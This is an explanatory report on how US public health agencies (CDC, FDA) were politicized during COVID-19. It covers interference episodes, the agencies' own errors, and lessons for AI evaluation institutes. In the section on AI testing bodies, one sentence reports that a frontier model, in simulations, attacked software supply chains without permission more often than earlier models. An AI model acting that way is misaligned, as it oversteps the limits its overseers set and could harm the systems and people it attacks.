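# The politicization of public health agencies in the COVID-19 pandemic as a precedent for AI safety bodies

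## The agencies, their powers and what politicization means

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are the main technical agencies in US public health. CDC tracks diseases and advises on how to stop them. FDA decides which drugs, vaccines and medical tests companies may sell. Both were widely respected when the COVID-19 pandemic began in early 2020, but over the next few years they became partisan targets and public trust in them fell. Governments now rely on much smaller and newer technical bodies to test advanced artificial intelligence for dangerous abilities. A crisis over AI could put those bodies in roughly the same position as CDC in 2020. How far the comparison holds depends on what powers the health agencies had, who oversaw them, and what went wrong when they became politicized.

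### Who could order what

Most public health power in the United States belongs to the states. They hold the "police power", a general authority to make laws for the health, safety and morals of their inhabitants, while the federal government has only the powers the Constitution lists. *Scope of CDC Authority Under Section 361* (Shen, 2021), a legal analysis for Congress, reports that in 2020 states and localities issued the stay-at-home orders that shut nonessential businesses, the limits on gatherings, the mask rules and the quarantines for travelers from other states. The federal government supplied money, guidance and technical help. At a White House briefing in November 2020, the official phrase for this was "federally supported, state managed, and locally executed".

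So CDC, with nearly 13,000 employees, mostly advises. It collects data on outbreaks and publishes guidance, which a governor can adopt, adapt or ignore.

CDC has some binding power of its own, chiefly under Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944. That section lets the federal health secretary make regulations "necessary" to keep communicable diseases from entering the country or crossing state lines, and the secretary has delegated this power to CDC and FDA. The statute's listed measures include fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals. Officials may also detain people, but only for diseases that the president has named in an executive order. The person must be arriving from abroad, or be infected and likely to carry the disease, directly or through others, from one state to another. People who break the regulations can be jailed for up to a year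 and fined up to $100,000, or $250,000 if someone dies as a result.

In 2020 it was unclear how much further Section 361 went. Shen finds two plausible readings. Under the narrow one, the government may do only what enforcing a quarantine requires. Under the broad one, it may impose any evidence-based health measure that avoids major political and economic questions, which might include a mask mandate. In September 2020 CDC went at least as far as the broad reading, and further than any previous use of Section 361, when it halted evictions nationwide for certain tenants earning less than $99,000 a year. It reasoned that evicted people end up homeless or in crowded housing and spread the virus.

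The eviction order was an exception. A restaurant that closed in the spring of 2020 generally did so because a governor or mayor had ordered it. The governor may well have cited CDC, so the agency could be blamed for rules it had not made.

Unlike CDC's guidance, FDA's decisions are binding. A company must normally get FDA's approval, or an equivalent license or clearance, before it can sell a new drug, vaccine or medical device. In a declared emergency, FDA can instead issue an emergency use authorization, which temporarily permits an unapproved product, or a new use of an approved one, on less evidence than full approval needs. The first three COVID-19 vaccines reached Americans this way between December 2020 and February 2021. The two agencies therefore attract different kinds of pressure. Politicians who want a product on the market by a certain date need FDA to permit it by then, while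 those who want schools open or closed don't need CDC's permission but want its guidance to support their position.

### Appointees, scientists and advisers

Both agencies sit inside the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose secretary the president appoints. *Structural Characteristics That Can Help Insulate HHS Agencies against Potential Political Interference* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a very small number of political appointees above a very large career staff. In August 2022, CDC had 12,952 employees and two political appointees in its senior posts, the director and a senior counselor. FDA's number varied more. Pink Sheet's *How Can FDA Avoid Political Interference?*, a trade-press summary of the GAO report, gives five appointees in 2016, ten in 2020 and three in 2022.

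A few people can have great influence over an agency if they hold its top jobs and the president can remove them at will. No statute set a fixed term for the head of CDC or FDA, or required either to have scientific or medical expertise. The Senate had to confirm FDA's commissioner but, at that time, not CDC's director, whose post no statute explicitly established. An agency inside a department also takes direction from the secretary and may need the department's consent before it changes a policy. GAO contrasts this arrangement with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms. A new president who dislikes an agency's decisions can replace CDC's director right away but has to wait for vacancies on the Fed's board.

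Emergencies bring agencies even closer to political leaders. The White House set up a Coronavirus Task Force in January 2020, and the Biden administration replaced it with a response team a year later. Central coordination is hard to avoid when a dozen departments have to act together, but senior agency officials told GAO that it also creates more opportunities for interference.

Advisory committees can help protect agencies from politicization. These panels of outside experts advise agencies on scientific questions, and federal law requires their membership to be balanced in viewpoint and their advice to be open to the public. The most relevant here is the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises CDC on which vaccines to recommend and for whom. CDC's director can reject ACIP's recommendations, but because they are public, outsiders can see when the director departs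 from them and ask why. This protection works only if members are chosen for their expertise, and an advisory committee's structure does not guarantee that.

### The bodies that test AI

An AI evaluation institute is a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, for dangerous abilities and advises on the results. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, including for their ability to help with cyberattacks, biology and chemistry and to act on their own. Its results go to the companies, national security agencies and policymakers, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It also publishes some results.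 In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attacked software supply chains without permission more often than the company's earlier models had. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Its duties include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that such agreements let the government examine models before their public release, and that Google,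 Microsoft and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing them. The center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Institutes of this kind usually cannot block a release. Their advisory role is something like CDC's in 2020, and they have none of FDA's control over the market.

### Three forms of politicization

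A technical body is politicized when its decisions, staff or reputation come to depend on party politics. The word "politicization" covers at least three different things, and people often confuse them when arguing about the pandemic.

*Political interference* is pressure from elected or appointed officials that alters, delays or suppresses a technical finding or decision. Official definitions differ on whether it requires intent. GAO's *Experts Identified Safeguards to Help Selected HHS Agencies* (2023) adapts its definition from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and counts influence that "seeks to undermine" an agency's impartiality, nonpartisanship and professional judgment. Under that wording, someone has to prove the official's intent. HHS officials told GAO that they use a broader definition, which also covers inappropriate meddling that in fact undermines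 those qualities, whatever its purpose. The broader definition looks more usable, because an official who strikes a paragraph from a scientific report can nearly always offer an innocent motive.

*Partisan trust* means that people's trust in an agency depends on their party, and it often switches sides when the government changes. Because it is an attitude among the public, it can develop even when no official has interfered with a finding. Interference can increase it, but so can an agency's own mistakes or a party leader's attacks on an agency that is doing its job well. The damage also differs from that of interference, because the science may be sound and still not reach people who have stopped listening to the agency.

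A *takeover* is the replacement of an agency's leaders, advisers or procedures so that it serves the aims of those in power. It changes who makes the decisions, rather than influencing a particular decision as interference does, and may make later interference unnecessary. It is also the form of politicization that most resembles ordinary government, because voters elect presidents partly to appoint people, and every step of a takeover may be lawful. A new director with new priorities is not evidence of a takeover. A better test is whether the agency can still publish a finding that embarrasses the people who appointed its head.

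### Where legitimate control ends

Elected officials are entitled to set policy. Deciding how much schooling to give up to reduce infections is partly a question of values, and an epidemiologist has no special claim to answer that part. The harm begins when officials change or hide the findings on which the policy rests. Voters can judge a president's decision to buy a drug despite evidence that it does not work, unless the president's staff have removed that evidence from what the public sees.

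In May 2023 GAO brought together 11 experts, including former federal officials and political scientists, to discuss what kinds of political involvement in an agency's work are proper. They thought a political appointee or elected official could properly ask an agency to prioritize or speed up a project, and one added that officials may properly weigh risks and trade-offs. They thought it improper to interfere with the integrity of the scientific process, or to distort or misuse the science behind a decision.

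One of the cases before them shows both sides of the line. In March 2020 President Trump said that trials of two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, were giving encouraging results against COVID-19 and that Americans would have the drugs almost immediately. About a week later another part of HHS asked FDA for an emergency use authorization, and FDA granted it in two days, on evidence that several former FDA officials considered largely anecdotal. FDA revoked it about three months later, after a large randomized trial had found no benefit. Asking FDA to review the drugs, and to hurry, would have been quite normal, the experts said. What troubled them was that the announcement seemed to have come before any review. (They were discussing an allegation. GAO did not ask them to rule on whether interference had taken place, and HHS would neither confirm nor deny the account.)

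Political involvement is harder to judge in recommendations than in findings. "This drug does not reduce deaths" is a finding, while "Vaccinated people can take off their masks" combines findings with a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and a White House might reasonably want a say in that judgment. The line is even less clear in an emergency, when acting before all the evidence is in may be the right course. The panel proposed that officials who override or preempt a technical process disclose it, so that the public knows which part of a decision came from the scientists. One expert warned that such openness slows decisions down, and another that staff may be less frank if an unpopular opinion could become public.

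Some critics think the distinction is naive. *COVID-19 Exposed the Truth About the CDC*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that bureaucrats depend on politicians for their jobs and politicians want to look good to voters, so an agency under any president will bend its science to suit politicians. It gives examples from both the Trump and Biden administrations and proposes a much narrower CDC. It also quotes James Mason, a former CDC director, who in 2007 called some political oversight of the agency "inherent and necessary".

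Much of this argument is right, and GAO's experts also said that no agency is fully insulated from political influence. But that doesn't make every kind of influence the same. Reason's own main charge is that CDC officials hid, ignored or distorted data, sometimes to appease their political superiors. That charge is about findings, and it has force only if setting an agency's priorities differs from doctoring its results. The argument does show that someone has to enforce this distinction.

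During the pandemic, public health agencies had few ways to enforce limits on political interference. In April 2022, GAO reported that CDC, FDA and two sister agencies had no procedures that defined political interference or told staff how to report it. Employees at three of the four said they had seen what might be interference but had not reported it. In October 2024, more than four years after the first allegations, CDC adopted a policy that expressly prohibits political interference.

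## Political interference with CDC and FDA decisions, 2020–2021

CDC, FDA and two sister agencies could not identify any formal internal allegations of political interference from 2010 through 2021, according to GAO's *Scientific Integrity* (2022). Some employees told GAO that they had seen possible interference but hadn't reported it. Some feared retaliation, some didn't know how to report it, and some assumed that their leaders already knew. That last assumption was often right, since the agency's director had taken the relevant phone call in several of the episodes below. HHS has since offered optional training that covers reporting, and 131 CDC employees had taken it by March 2025.

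Most of the evidence comes from Congress, where each party investigated the other's president. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which Democrats ran until the end of 2022, examined the Trump administration. Republicans then ran its successor, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic, and made their main charges against the Biden administration in its *After Action Review of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024).

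The best-known count comes from Democrats on the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, whose report *The Trump Administration's Pattern of Political Interference in the Nation's Coronavirus Response* lists 88 incidents. The staff published a first list of 61 on October 30, 2020, four days before the presidential election. They drew on press reports and their own investigation, and counted cases where the administration intervened in the health response through executive action or public or private pressure. They did not try to include every false statement by Trump or his appointees.

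This count is broad. It includes the halt to funding for the World Health Organization and the refusal to buy protective equipment centrally, which were policy choices, whatever their merits, and altered no technical finding. A single dispute can also appear as several entries, so the 88 entries are best read as leads. The later interviews with officials give a clearer account of how the pressure worked. Officials described limits on who could speak, edits to guidance, demands on scientific publications, and a push for approvals, which was the only one of these that fell mainly on FDA.

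### Who could speak

In January and February 2020, CDC held 17 telephone briefings for reporters. At the February 25 briefing, Nancy Messonnier, who ran its center for immunization and respiratory diseases, said the virus would spread in the United States and might severely disrupt everyday life. Share prices fell sharply. Messonnier later confirmed to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that the briefing had angered the president. Within hours of the briefing, the health secretary, Alex Azar, held another and said the government had contained the disease. He also called Messonnier, who remembered being upset afterward. The next day, CDC identified the first American infection with no link to travel.

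That same day, Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the White House task force, and Pence's chief of staff told government press officers that the vice president's office would have to approve coronavirus media requests. CDC director Robert Redfield said the White House had until then approved everything CDC proposed. The briefings then stopped for about three months, during the first wave of the pandemic in the country.

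Hardly anyone had to say no. CDC would ask to hold a briefing, hear nothing, and be unable to go ahead without a yes. Eventually, according to Anne Schuchat, the agency's second-in-command, staff stopped asking. There was at least one outright refusal, in early April, when CDC wanted to report that the virus could kill children and to recommend cloth face coverings. An aide to Pence thought that this would duplicate the White House's own briefings. (A senior CDC press official did not remember the White House covering those exact topics, or going into the same depth.)

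Some of this is ordinary crisis management. A government in an epidemic has good reason to want one message, and requiring a central office to see interview requests doesn't suppress any science. But officials also held back accurate information because it was alarming. When briefings resumed in June, Jay Butler, CDC's deputy director for infectious diseases, said that strict measures might have to return if cases rose dramatically. He heard secondhand that this had displeased Michael Caputo, a political ally whom Trump had put in charge of HHS communications. Butler gave one more briefing, and then the invitations stopped.

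### Guidance and orders written elsewhere

In 2020 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, often decided what guidance CDC could post on its website, and therefore what CDC advised. Redfield told the Democratic-led subcommittee that he usually could not issue coronavirus guidance until OMB approved it.

The guidance for churches was the most contentious case. CDC drafted it in April, White House officials edited the draft, and CDC did not accept all the edits. One official then proposed having a small group finish it without CDC. On May 22 Trump announced that the guidance was coming. Butler's team had not known about the announcement in advance, and in the rush CDC posted its own version. The following evening Redfield and the White House had the team replace it with a version that dropped the advice on face coverings, online services and limiting choirs.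 Butler, a churchgoer himself, made the switch and wrote to his colleagues that the new version was not good public health.

The change to testing guidance in August affected far more people. CDC had been recommending a test for every close contact of an infected person, because people without symptoms also spread the virus. Scott Atlas, a radiologist, joined the White House as an adviser in late July. After an Oval Office meeting on August 10, Deborah Birx, the task force's coordinator, wrote in an email that Atlas wanted to test only the sick and thought finding cases was bad for the president's reelection. On August 24, CDC stopped recommending tests for all close contacts. The task force had approved a draft telling contacts to isolate for 14 days, and Brett Giroir, the administration's testing chief, was surprised that the published text omitted this advice. CDC reversed itself on September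 18 after an outcry from public health experts.

The line about reelection is Birx's account of a rival's opinion, and firsthand accounts of that kind deserve some caution. She also blamed the guidance for a dramatic drop in testing, but infections were also falling in those weeks, which by itself reduces demand for tests. The case for calling this interference depends on neither point. A president can decide to test fewer healthy people and defend the decision in public, but here the White House got its preference published as the advice of CDC's scientists.

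The White House used CDC's legal powers in much the same way. On March 20, 2020, CDC ordered the expulsion of certain migrants arriving at the land borders, including asylum seekers, citing Title 42, the part of federal law that contains its quarantine powers. Martin Cetron, who ran CDC's quarantine division, said the order came from outside the agency and that someone had "handed" it to his team. He recalled Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, speaking on calls about it. Cetron's staff reviewed the available data and could not substantiate the claimed threat, as the virus was already spreading much faster in parts of the United States. He asked to be excused from the work, and Redfield signed the order.

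That summer Cetron's division proposed a federal mask requirement on public transport, which the transport industry wanted. Administration officials told CDC it would not happen. Redfield did push back on cruise ships. He wanted to keep them in port until March 2021. When Pence rejected that, Redfield drafted an order requiring cruise lines to show they could sail safely before taking passengers. He thought he might lose his job for signing it. CDC issued the order on October 30.

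### The weekly report

The *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* is CDC's scientific bulletin, and doctors and health departments rely on it for early findings. Before the pandemic, officials outside CDC had no part in editing it and did not see drafts. This changed in May 2020, after Schuchat published an account of the virus's early spread that did not say the administration had done everything possible. Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, called her about it, the only such call in her 33 years at the agency. Two of Redfield's aides told the Democratic-led subcommittee that Azar had threatened to take over approval of the bulletin if CDC didn't cooperate. CDC compromised by sending summaries of forthcoming articles to political appointees at HHS.

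That gave Caputo's adviser Paul Alexander material to work with. The subcommittee counted at least 19 CDC scientific reports, nearly all of them in the bulletin, that HHS officials tried to alter, delay, rebut or block between May and December. They succeeded in changing or delaying at least five. An article on early spread had the word "Limited" added to its title. A report on an outbreak at a Georgia summer camp came out two days late and without its opening reference to schools, about fifteen minutes after Redfield had finished testifying to Congress. A report on the surge in hydroxychloroquine prescriptions was due on June 30 and appeared on September 4.

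In August Alexander emailed a demand to halt all the reports until he could read and adjust them. An editor, Christine Casey, was alarmed enough to wake a superior at 2 a.m. She testified that the superior later told her, on Redfield's instruction, to delete the email. She printed a copy before deleting it. Redfield denied giving this instruction, and the superior said he did not recall passing one on.

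Only five of the 19 attempts succeeded, and CDC officials told the subcommittee that the bulletin's scientific integrity had remained intact. Alexander mostly had to argue with the career editors because they still controlled the bulletin's text, but they had no such control over the guidance.

### Approvals at FDA

The legal standard helps explain why the hydroxychloroquine authorization of March 2020, which FDA withdrew in June, was so easy to get. FDA must find a product safe and effective to license it, but can authorize emergency use if the product may be effective and its likely benefits outweigh its risks. When a new disease has no proven treatment, a few encouraging reports can seem to meet that test, and a reviewer has few grounds to refuse. In April the administration removed Rick Bright, who ran the HHS office that funds new drugs and vaccines. Bright said he lost the post for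 resisting pressure to promote hydroxychloroquine. The Democrats include this episode among their 88 instances of political interference.

On August 23, 2020, Trump announced that FDA had given an emergency authorization to convalescent plasma, the antibody-carrying part of blood from people who have recovered. He made the announcement the evening before the Republican convention opened and a day after he accused a "deep state" at FDA of slowing down vaccines and treatments. FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, appeared with him and said that plasma would have saved 35 out of 100 people sick with COVID-19.

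The 35 percent figure came from patients in a national program led by the Mayo Clinic. Within a week, 13.7 percent of those who received plasma with few antibodies had died, compared with 8.9 percent of those who received plasma rich in antibodies. The death rate was about 35 percent lower in relative terms, but the absolute difference was roughly 5 patients in 100. Everyone in the program received plasma, so the comparison could not show how many lives it saved compared with no plasma. Hahn apologized the next day for confusing relative with absolute risk. FDA kept the authorization and later narrowed it to plasma with high antibody levels. The data perhaps made "may be effective" a defensible conclusion, but they did not support the claim Hahn had made at an event organized by the White House.

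A few weeks later, FDA did resist political pressure. Its reviewers wanted vaccine companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose before seeking an emergency authorization, so that most serious side effects would have time to appear. This made authorization before the November 3 election practically impossible. Trump said the plan sounded political, and the White House held up the guidance. On October 6, FDA published the same criteria in briefing papers for a public meeting of its outside vaccine advisers. The White House cleared the guidance later that day.

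FDA could apply its vaccine guidance even while the White House held it up, because the guidance only described what FDA's reviewers would ask for. Companies still needed those reviewers' approval and already knew the terms. Nine vaccine makers had also pledged in September to wait for adequate trial results, presumably because healthy people will refuse a vaccine that looks rushed. Peter Marks, who ran FDA's vaccine center, had said he would resign rather than approve an unproven vaccine. The public advisory meeting also gave FDA a way to publish the terms without going through OMB. FDA's power to make binding decisions helped, but it had the same power when it made its decisions on hydroxychloroquine in March and plasma in August. Neither of those treatments had gone before a public advisory meeting, and neither had a manufacturer with so much to lose from a hasty decision.

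### The charges against the Biden administration

The most detailed Republican charge also centers on Marks. Pfizer applied for a full license for its vaccine in May 2021, and a priority review would have run until about January 2022. According to the Republican-led subcommittee, Marion Gruber, the head of FDA's vaccine office, and her deputy Philip Krause first agreed with Marks on a target date of mid-October, and then on September 15. When Marks asked for an earlier date, Gruber replied that this would mean cutting corners. One of her concerns was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that safety monitoring had detected in young males. In testimony that the chair read out at the House Judiciary Committee's *Follow the Science?* (2024) hearing, she said reviewers were still deciding what further studies Pfizer would have to do.

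In July, Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, put Marks in charge of the review. FDA approved the vaccine on August 23, and the next day the defense secretary made vaccination compulsory for the armed forces. Without that approval, he would have needed a presidential waiver.

The wish for mandates probably played some part in speeding up the license. Gruber met with Marks and Woodcock on July 19, 2021, and wrote a summary two days later. According to the summary, Marks and Woodcock were worried about the rising Delta wave and said that states could not require an unlicensed vaccine and that hesitant people would accept a licensed one more readily. Krause remembered the same. Woodcock and Marks could not recall in 2024 who had raised mandates, but a written note from that week is better evidence than a gap in memory three years later.

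The evidence that the White House was behind the pressure is much weaker. Marks testified that he had pressed for the earlier date on his own, and Krause said that he had no direct knowledge of outside interference. Woodcock acknowledged talking to the White House about the application, but a government lawyer stopped her from saying whether they had discussed the date. Gruber eventually signed the approval and testified that she considered the vaccine safe and effective. The pressure changed the timetable and who ran the review, but there is no sign that it reversed the scientific conclusion.

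Boosters are a clearer case of politicians acting before scientists had reviewed the evidence. On August 18, 2021, President Biden and the health agencies announced a plan to offer all adults a third dose starting the week of September 20, subject to review by FDA and ACIP, neither of which had yet reviewed the evidence. At the end of the month, *The New York Times* reported that Gruber and Krause were leaving FDA and that the announcement had upset both. In September, they and 16 other scientists argued in the medical journal *The Lancet* that two doses still protected most people well against severe disease and that needless boosters could damage trust in vaccines generally. Woodcock told the Republican-led subcommittee that she had never read the article, because she already knew the data.

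She defended the announcement on the grounds that it came with caveats, was made in an emergency, and concerned another dose of a familiar product. That defense has some merit. But naming a week meant that FDA had to either meet the president's date or visibly miss it, and Trump's praise of hydroxychloroquine had put the agency in a similar position. The decisions that followed were more reassuring. FDA's outside advisers voted against boosters for the general population, and on September 22 the agency authorized them only for people over 65 and those at high risk, including because of their jobs. ACIP then voted 9 to 6 against including people on the basis of their jobs, and CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, overruled the committee the next day.

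Republicans call this an apparent attempt to satisfy Biden. They cite no request from the White House, however, and Walensky's decision matched FDA's. She acted within her powers, and anyone could compare her decision with the committee's vote. (Azar had tried something similar in December 2020, when he twice telephoned Redfield to ask him to reject ACIP's advice on who should get the first vaccines. CDC adopted the advice.)

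The third charge concerns CDC's February 2021 guidance on reopening schools. Before publishing it, CDC shared a draft with the American Federation of Teachers, a large union allied with the Democrats, and accepted some of the union's edits. Emails released that spring showed that two additions were close to the union's wording. One said that a new variant might require an update to the guidance, and the other dealt with remote work for high-risk staff. CDC replied that it routinely consults the groups its guidance affects.

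The Republicans are right to object that a political ally's wording went into a document that parents took to be scientific advice, even though consultation is normal and a union has no official power over CDC. They go much too far in concluding that many schools stayed closed because of it. States and school districts made those decisions, and many schools had been teaching remotely for most of a year before the guidance appeared. Outside drafting had also happened before. In July 2020 CDC posted a statement on the importance of reopening schools that, according to Schuchat, the agency had simply been given to post. The Democrats found that in April 2020 Trump officials had worked with executives of the meat company Smithfield Foods to weaken CDC's advice on an outbreak at one of the company's plants.

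### What each party left out

Neither inquiry closely examined its own party's conduct. The Fiscal Times' *Final House Covid Report Slams 'Reckless' Trump Administration Pandemic Response* reported that Steve Scalise, the senior Republican on the Democratic-led subcommittee, complained that Democrats had refused to investigate the union's role. The Democrats' account treats the Title 42 order as an abuse by Trump, although the Biden administration kept it in force for more than a year before trying to end it. The Republican-led subcommittee lists no finding on the White House's 2020 edits to CDC guidance. It accuses Kamala Harris of questioning a pre-election vaccine "without any evidence", though she spoke two weeks after the plasma announcement.

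The Democrats and Republicans also had unequal access to evidence. The Democrats kept collecting it after Trump left office, and in all obtained more than 200,000 pages of documents and interviewed 19 senior officials. The Republicans were investigating an administration still in power, whose lawyers sat in on interviews and told witnesses which questions not to answer. This may explain part of the difference in the weight of their evidence. But Redfield, whom Trump had appointed, said that officials had compromised CDC's guidance, and nothing the Republicans uncovered about 2021 resembles Alexander's demand to approve every scientific report before publication.

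## The agencies' own errors and overstated certainty

The CDC and the officials who spoke alongside it also made mistakes that political pressure doesn't explain, and these mistakes gave their opponents accurate criticisms to make.

People who complain that "the experts were wrong" usually conflate three different faults. Officials can be wrong in good faith, because the evidence was misleading or someone made a mistake in a laboratory. They can hide uncertainty by presenting something as settled when they don't know it. Or they can present a value judgment, such as whether fewer infections are worth closing a school, as if it were a scientific result. Some honest error is inevitable in a new epidemic, but officials can avoid the other two faults.

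### The test kits

CDC began developing a coronavirus test in January 2020, soon after China published the virus's genome. FDA authorized it in early February, and CDC sent kits to public health laboratories around the country. Within days some of them reported that the kits failed to give the expected results in trial runs. Until the laboratories could get those results, only CDC's own laboratory could test patients in the United States. CDC had a working kit in late February.

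The fullest public account is the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). CDC assigned the kit to a research laboratory with two or three scientists, a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year and no procedures for manufacturing kits. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. CDC had no samples of the virus, so the team needed synthetic viral material to check that the test worked. Outside manufacturers couldn't start making it for at least two weeks, so a second CDC laboratory made it instead. That laboratory used the same space to make the kit's reagents, the ingredients that detect the virus. It normally kept the two apart because a trace of viral material in the reagents can cause false positives. Staff worked from about four conflicting versions of the quality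 checks, and CDC shipped kits before finishing those checks.

FDA shares the blame for what followed. Amesh Adalja of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out in Healio's *COVID-19 pandemic tested CDC and FDA, exposing cracks* (2023) that the emergency declaration forced other test makers to seek an emergency authorization, which was slower than the usual route for a laboratory's own test. The restriction on outside laboratories developing tests came from FDA's rules, although Reason accuses CDC of imposing it. Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies* reports that FDA told laboratories at the end of February that they could use CDC's kit without the faulty reagents. Tom Frieden, who ran CDC under President Obama, told Healio that those weeks caused losses "in both lives and in CDC's reputation".

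Most of this was honest error under pressure, but the agency's silence afterward is harder to excuse. According to The Independent's *Coronavirus*, Redfield declined to discuss the failure with a House committee on March 11, citing an ongoing investigation. CDC completed an internal analysis on March 24 and kept it private. In December 2021 its scientists published their conclusion that contamination and a possible design flaw had caused false positives.

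### Masks

On February 29, 2020, the surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told the public on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that they were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public and that health workers needed them. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, gave similar advice the following week. The evidence did not support such a definite claim. *A Failure to Communicate?*, a 2021 article on pandemic messaging, describes the evidence on both the benefits and the harms of masks as limited at the time. Gupta's *New guidance on masks in public* cites a 2004 study of SARS, a related coronavirus, which found that people in Beijing who always wore a mask in public cut their risk by 70 percent.

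CDC changed its advice on April 3 and recommended cloth face coverings for everyone. Adams explained that recent studies had shown that many infected people have no symptoms and could be spreading the virus. That was a good reason to change the advice. But President Trump announced the change, and Good Morning America reported that he stressed it was voluntary and said he didn't think he would wear a mask himself.

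Fauci later said the early advice reflected worries about short supplies, Business Insider reported. Critics took this as an admission that officials had lied about masks to save them for hospitals. That charge goes too far, because Adams had mentioned health workers' needs in the same tweet. The American advice was not unusual, either. *Online National Health Agency Mask Guidance for the Public* compared national guidance at the end of March 2020 and found that, outside Asia and the Middle East, only Austria recommended masks in public. Officials were at fault for hiding uncertainty. Adams could have said that nobody knew how much masks helped and that nurses needed them more.

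Officials later erred in the other direction by overstating the evidence for masks. Reason magazine complains that Walensky, Redfield's successor, spent months citing a poor study of masks in schools. Even Frieden, who favors masks, estimates that they reduce infections by 10 to 80 percent, depending heavily on how consistently people wear them.

### Six feet and the air

The advice to stay six feet apart came from the belief that the virus travels mainly in droplets, which soon fall to the ground. In 2024 Fauci told congressional investigators that the rule "sort of just appeared" and that he knew of no studies supporting it. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci cited the remark in *The New York Times* as an example of how officials had lost the public's trust. In a reply on Jabberwocking, *It's not COVID that killed trust in experts. It's politics*, the liberal blogger Kevin Drum argued that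 Fauci had doubted only the exact distance, not the value of keeping apart.

Drum is right about that, but the exact distance mattered because many classrooms can't hold a full class with desks six feet apart, so the number helped decide whether children could attend every day. The World Health Organization (WHO) advised one meter, about half as far. CDC cut the distance to three feet for masked pupils in classrooms in March 2021, a year into the pandemic. If it had presented six feet as a cautious rule of thumb from the start, schools could have weighed it against the harm of keeping children at home.

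The droplet theory was an honest error that officials corrected slowly. Early advice concentrated on washing hands and disinfecting surfaces. Airborne spread is the main route, and infection from surfaces is far less common, according to *Social Media, Public Health, and Community Mitigation of COVID-19*. In May 2020, CDC's bulletin described a choir practice in Washington State after which 53 of the 61 people present had confirmed or probable infections. CDC acknowledged airborne spread on its website that October but did not list inhalation first among the routes of infection until May 2021. These dates fit the view of Lawrence Gostin, a health law scholar at Georgetown University who told Healio that CDC was slow, better than Drum's claim that scientists changed their advice quickly when new data arrived.

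### Vaccines and transmission

The main vaccine trials of 2020 measured whether vaccinated people fell ill, not whether they passed the virus on. Early studies of health workers then suggested that the vaccines also prevented most infections. In March 2021 Walensky went further and said on television that CDC's data suggested vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". Within days CDC qualified her statement, saying the evidence on transmission was still unclear.

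In May CDC announced that fully vaccinated people no longer had to wear masks or keep their distance indoors. About ten weeks later it told them to put masks back on in places where the virus was spreading fast, after an outbreak in Provincetown, Massachusetts, in which the Delta variant infected many vaccinated people.

Frieden called the Provincetown report a "game-changer" and said the new mask advice was correct but poorly explained. Adalja thought CDC had read too much into one unrepresentative outbreak, and that its guidance seemed inconsistent largely because it had not warned people that the advice might change as knowledge grew. Pablo Sánchez, a pediatrician then on ACIP, said the message from the start should have been that the vaccines prevent serious disease. People who expected more saw vaccinated friends get sick and stopped listening.

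Walensky ordered a review of CDC's performance in April 2022 and had the results by August. A longtime administrator from another health agency and three CDC leaders conducted the interviews. They found that CDC had been too slow to share data, had struggled to turn science into practical advice, and had given too little priority to communicating with the public. Walensky added that the staff were too academic and too focused on publishing. "In our big moment, our performance did not reliably meet expectations," she said. This was unusually frank for an agency head, but the main criticisms were about speed and clarity, and fixing those problems would not necessarily stop CDC from claiming more than it knows. Frieden and Gostin both wanted an independent inquiry like the 9/11 Commission.

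### Costs and dissent

School closures are the most important case of officials presenting a value judgment as science. Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue in their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025) that experts neglected the costs of such measures and discouraged people from raising them.

They set out their case in a Niskanen Center interview, *How Policymakers and Experts Failed the COVID test*. In 2019, reviews by WHO and Johns Hopkins had found weak evidence for masks, distancing and closures. The Johns Hopkins review had also warned that shutting schools and businesses would certainly be costly. A WHO team then visited China and came back praising the lockdown there. On March 16, 2020, modelers at Imperial College London projected about two million American deaths without strict measures, and the same day the White House advised governors to close schools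 wherever the virus was spreading locally. Macedo says that governments copied their neighbors more than they responded to their own infection rates. Several prominent epidemiologists and health officials, including Frieden, had doubted in March that lockdowns would work. By May such doubts were heard less often, and social media companies were removing posts that contradicted official policy. The idea of concentrating protection on the elderly, who were in far more danger, received little consideration.

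The argument from the old plans is weaker than it looks, because a measure can work even if the evidence for it is weak. WHO's 2019 guidance, written for influenza, also conditionally recommended both school closures and public masking in a severe epidemic. Macedo's claim that general lockdowns and school closures were ineffective is hard to settle by comparing places, because frightened people stay home without orders and hard-hit areas had more reason to stay shut. He concedes that protecting only the vulnerable might not have worked, and is most confident in the narrower claim that the alternatives deserved a much fuller debate.

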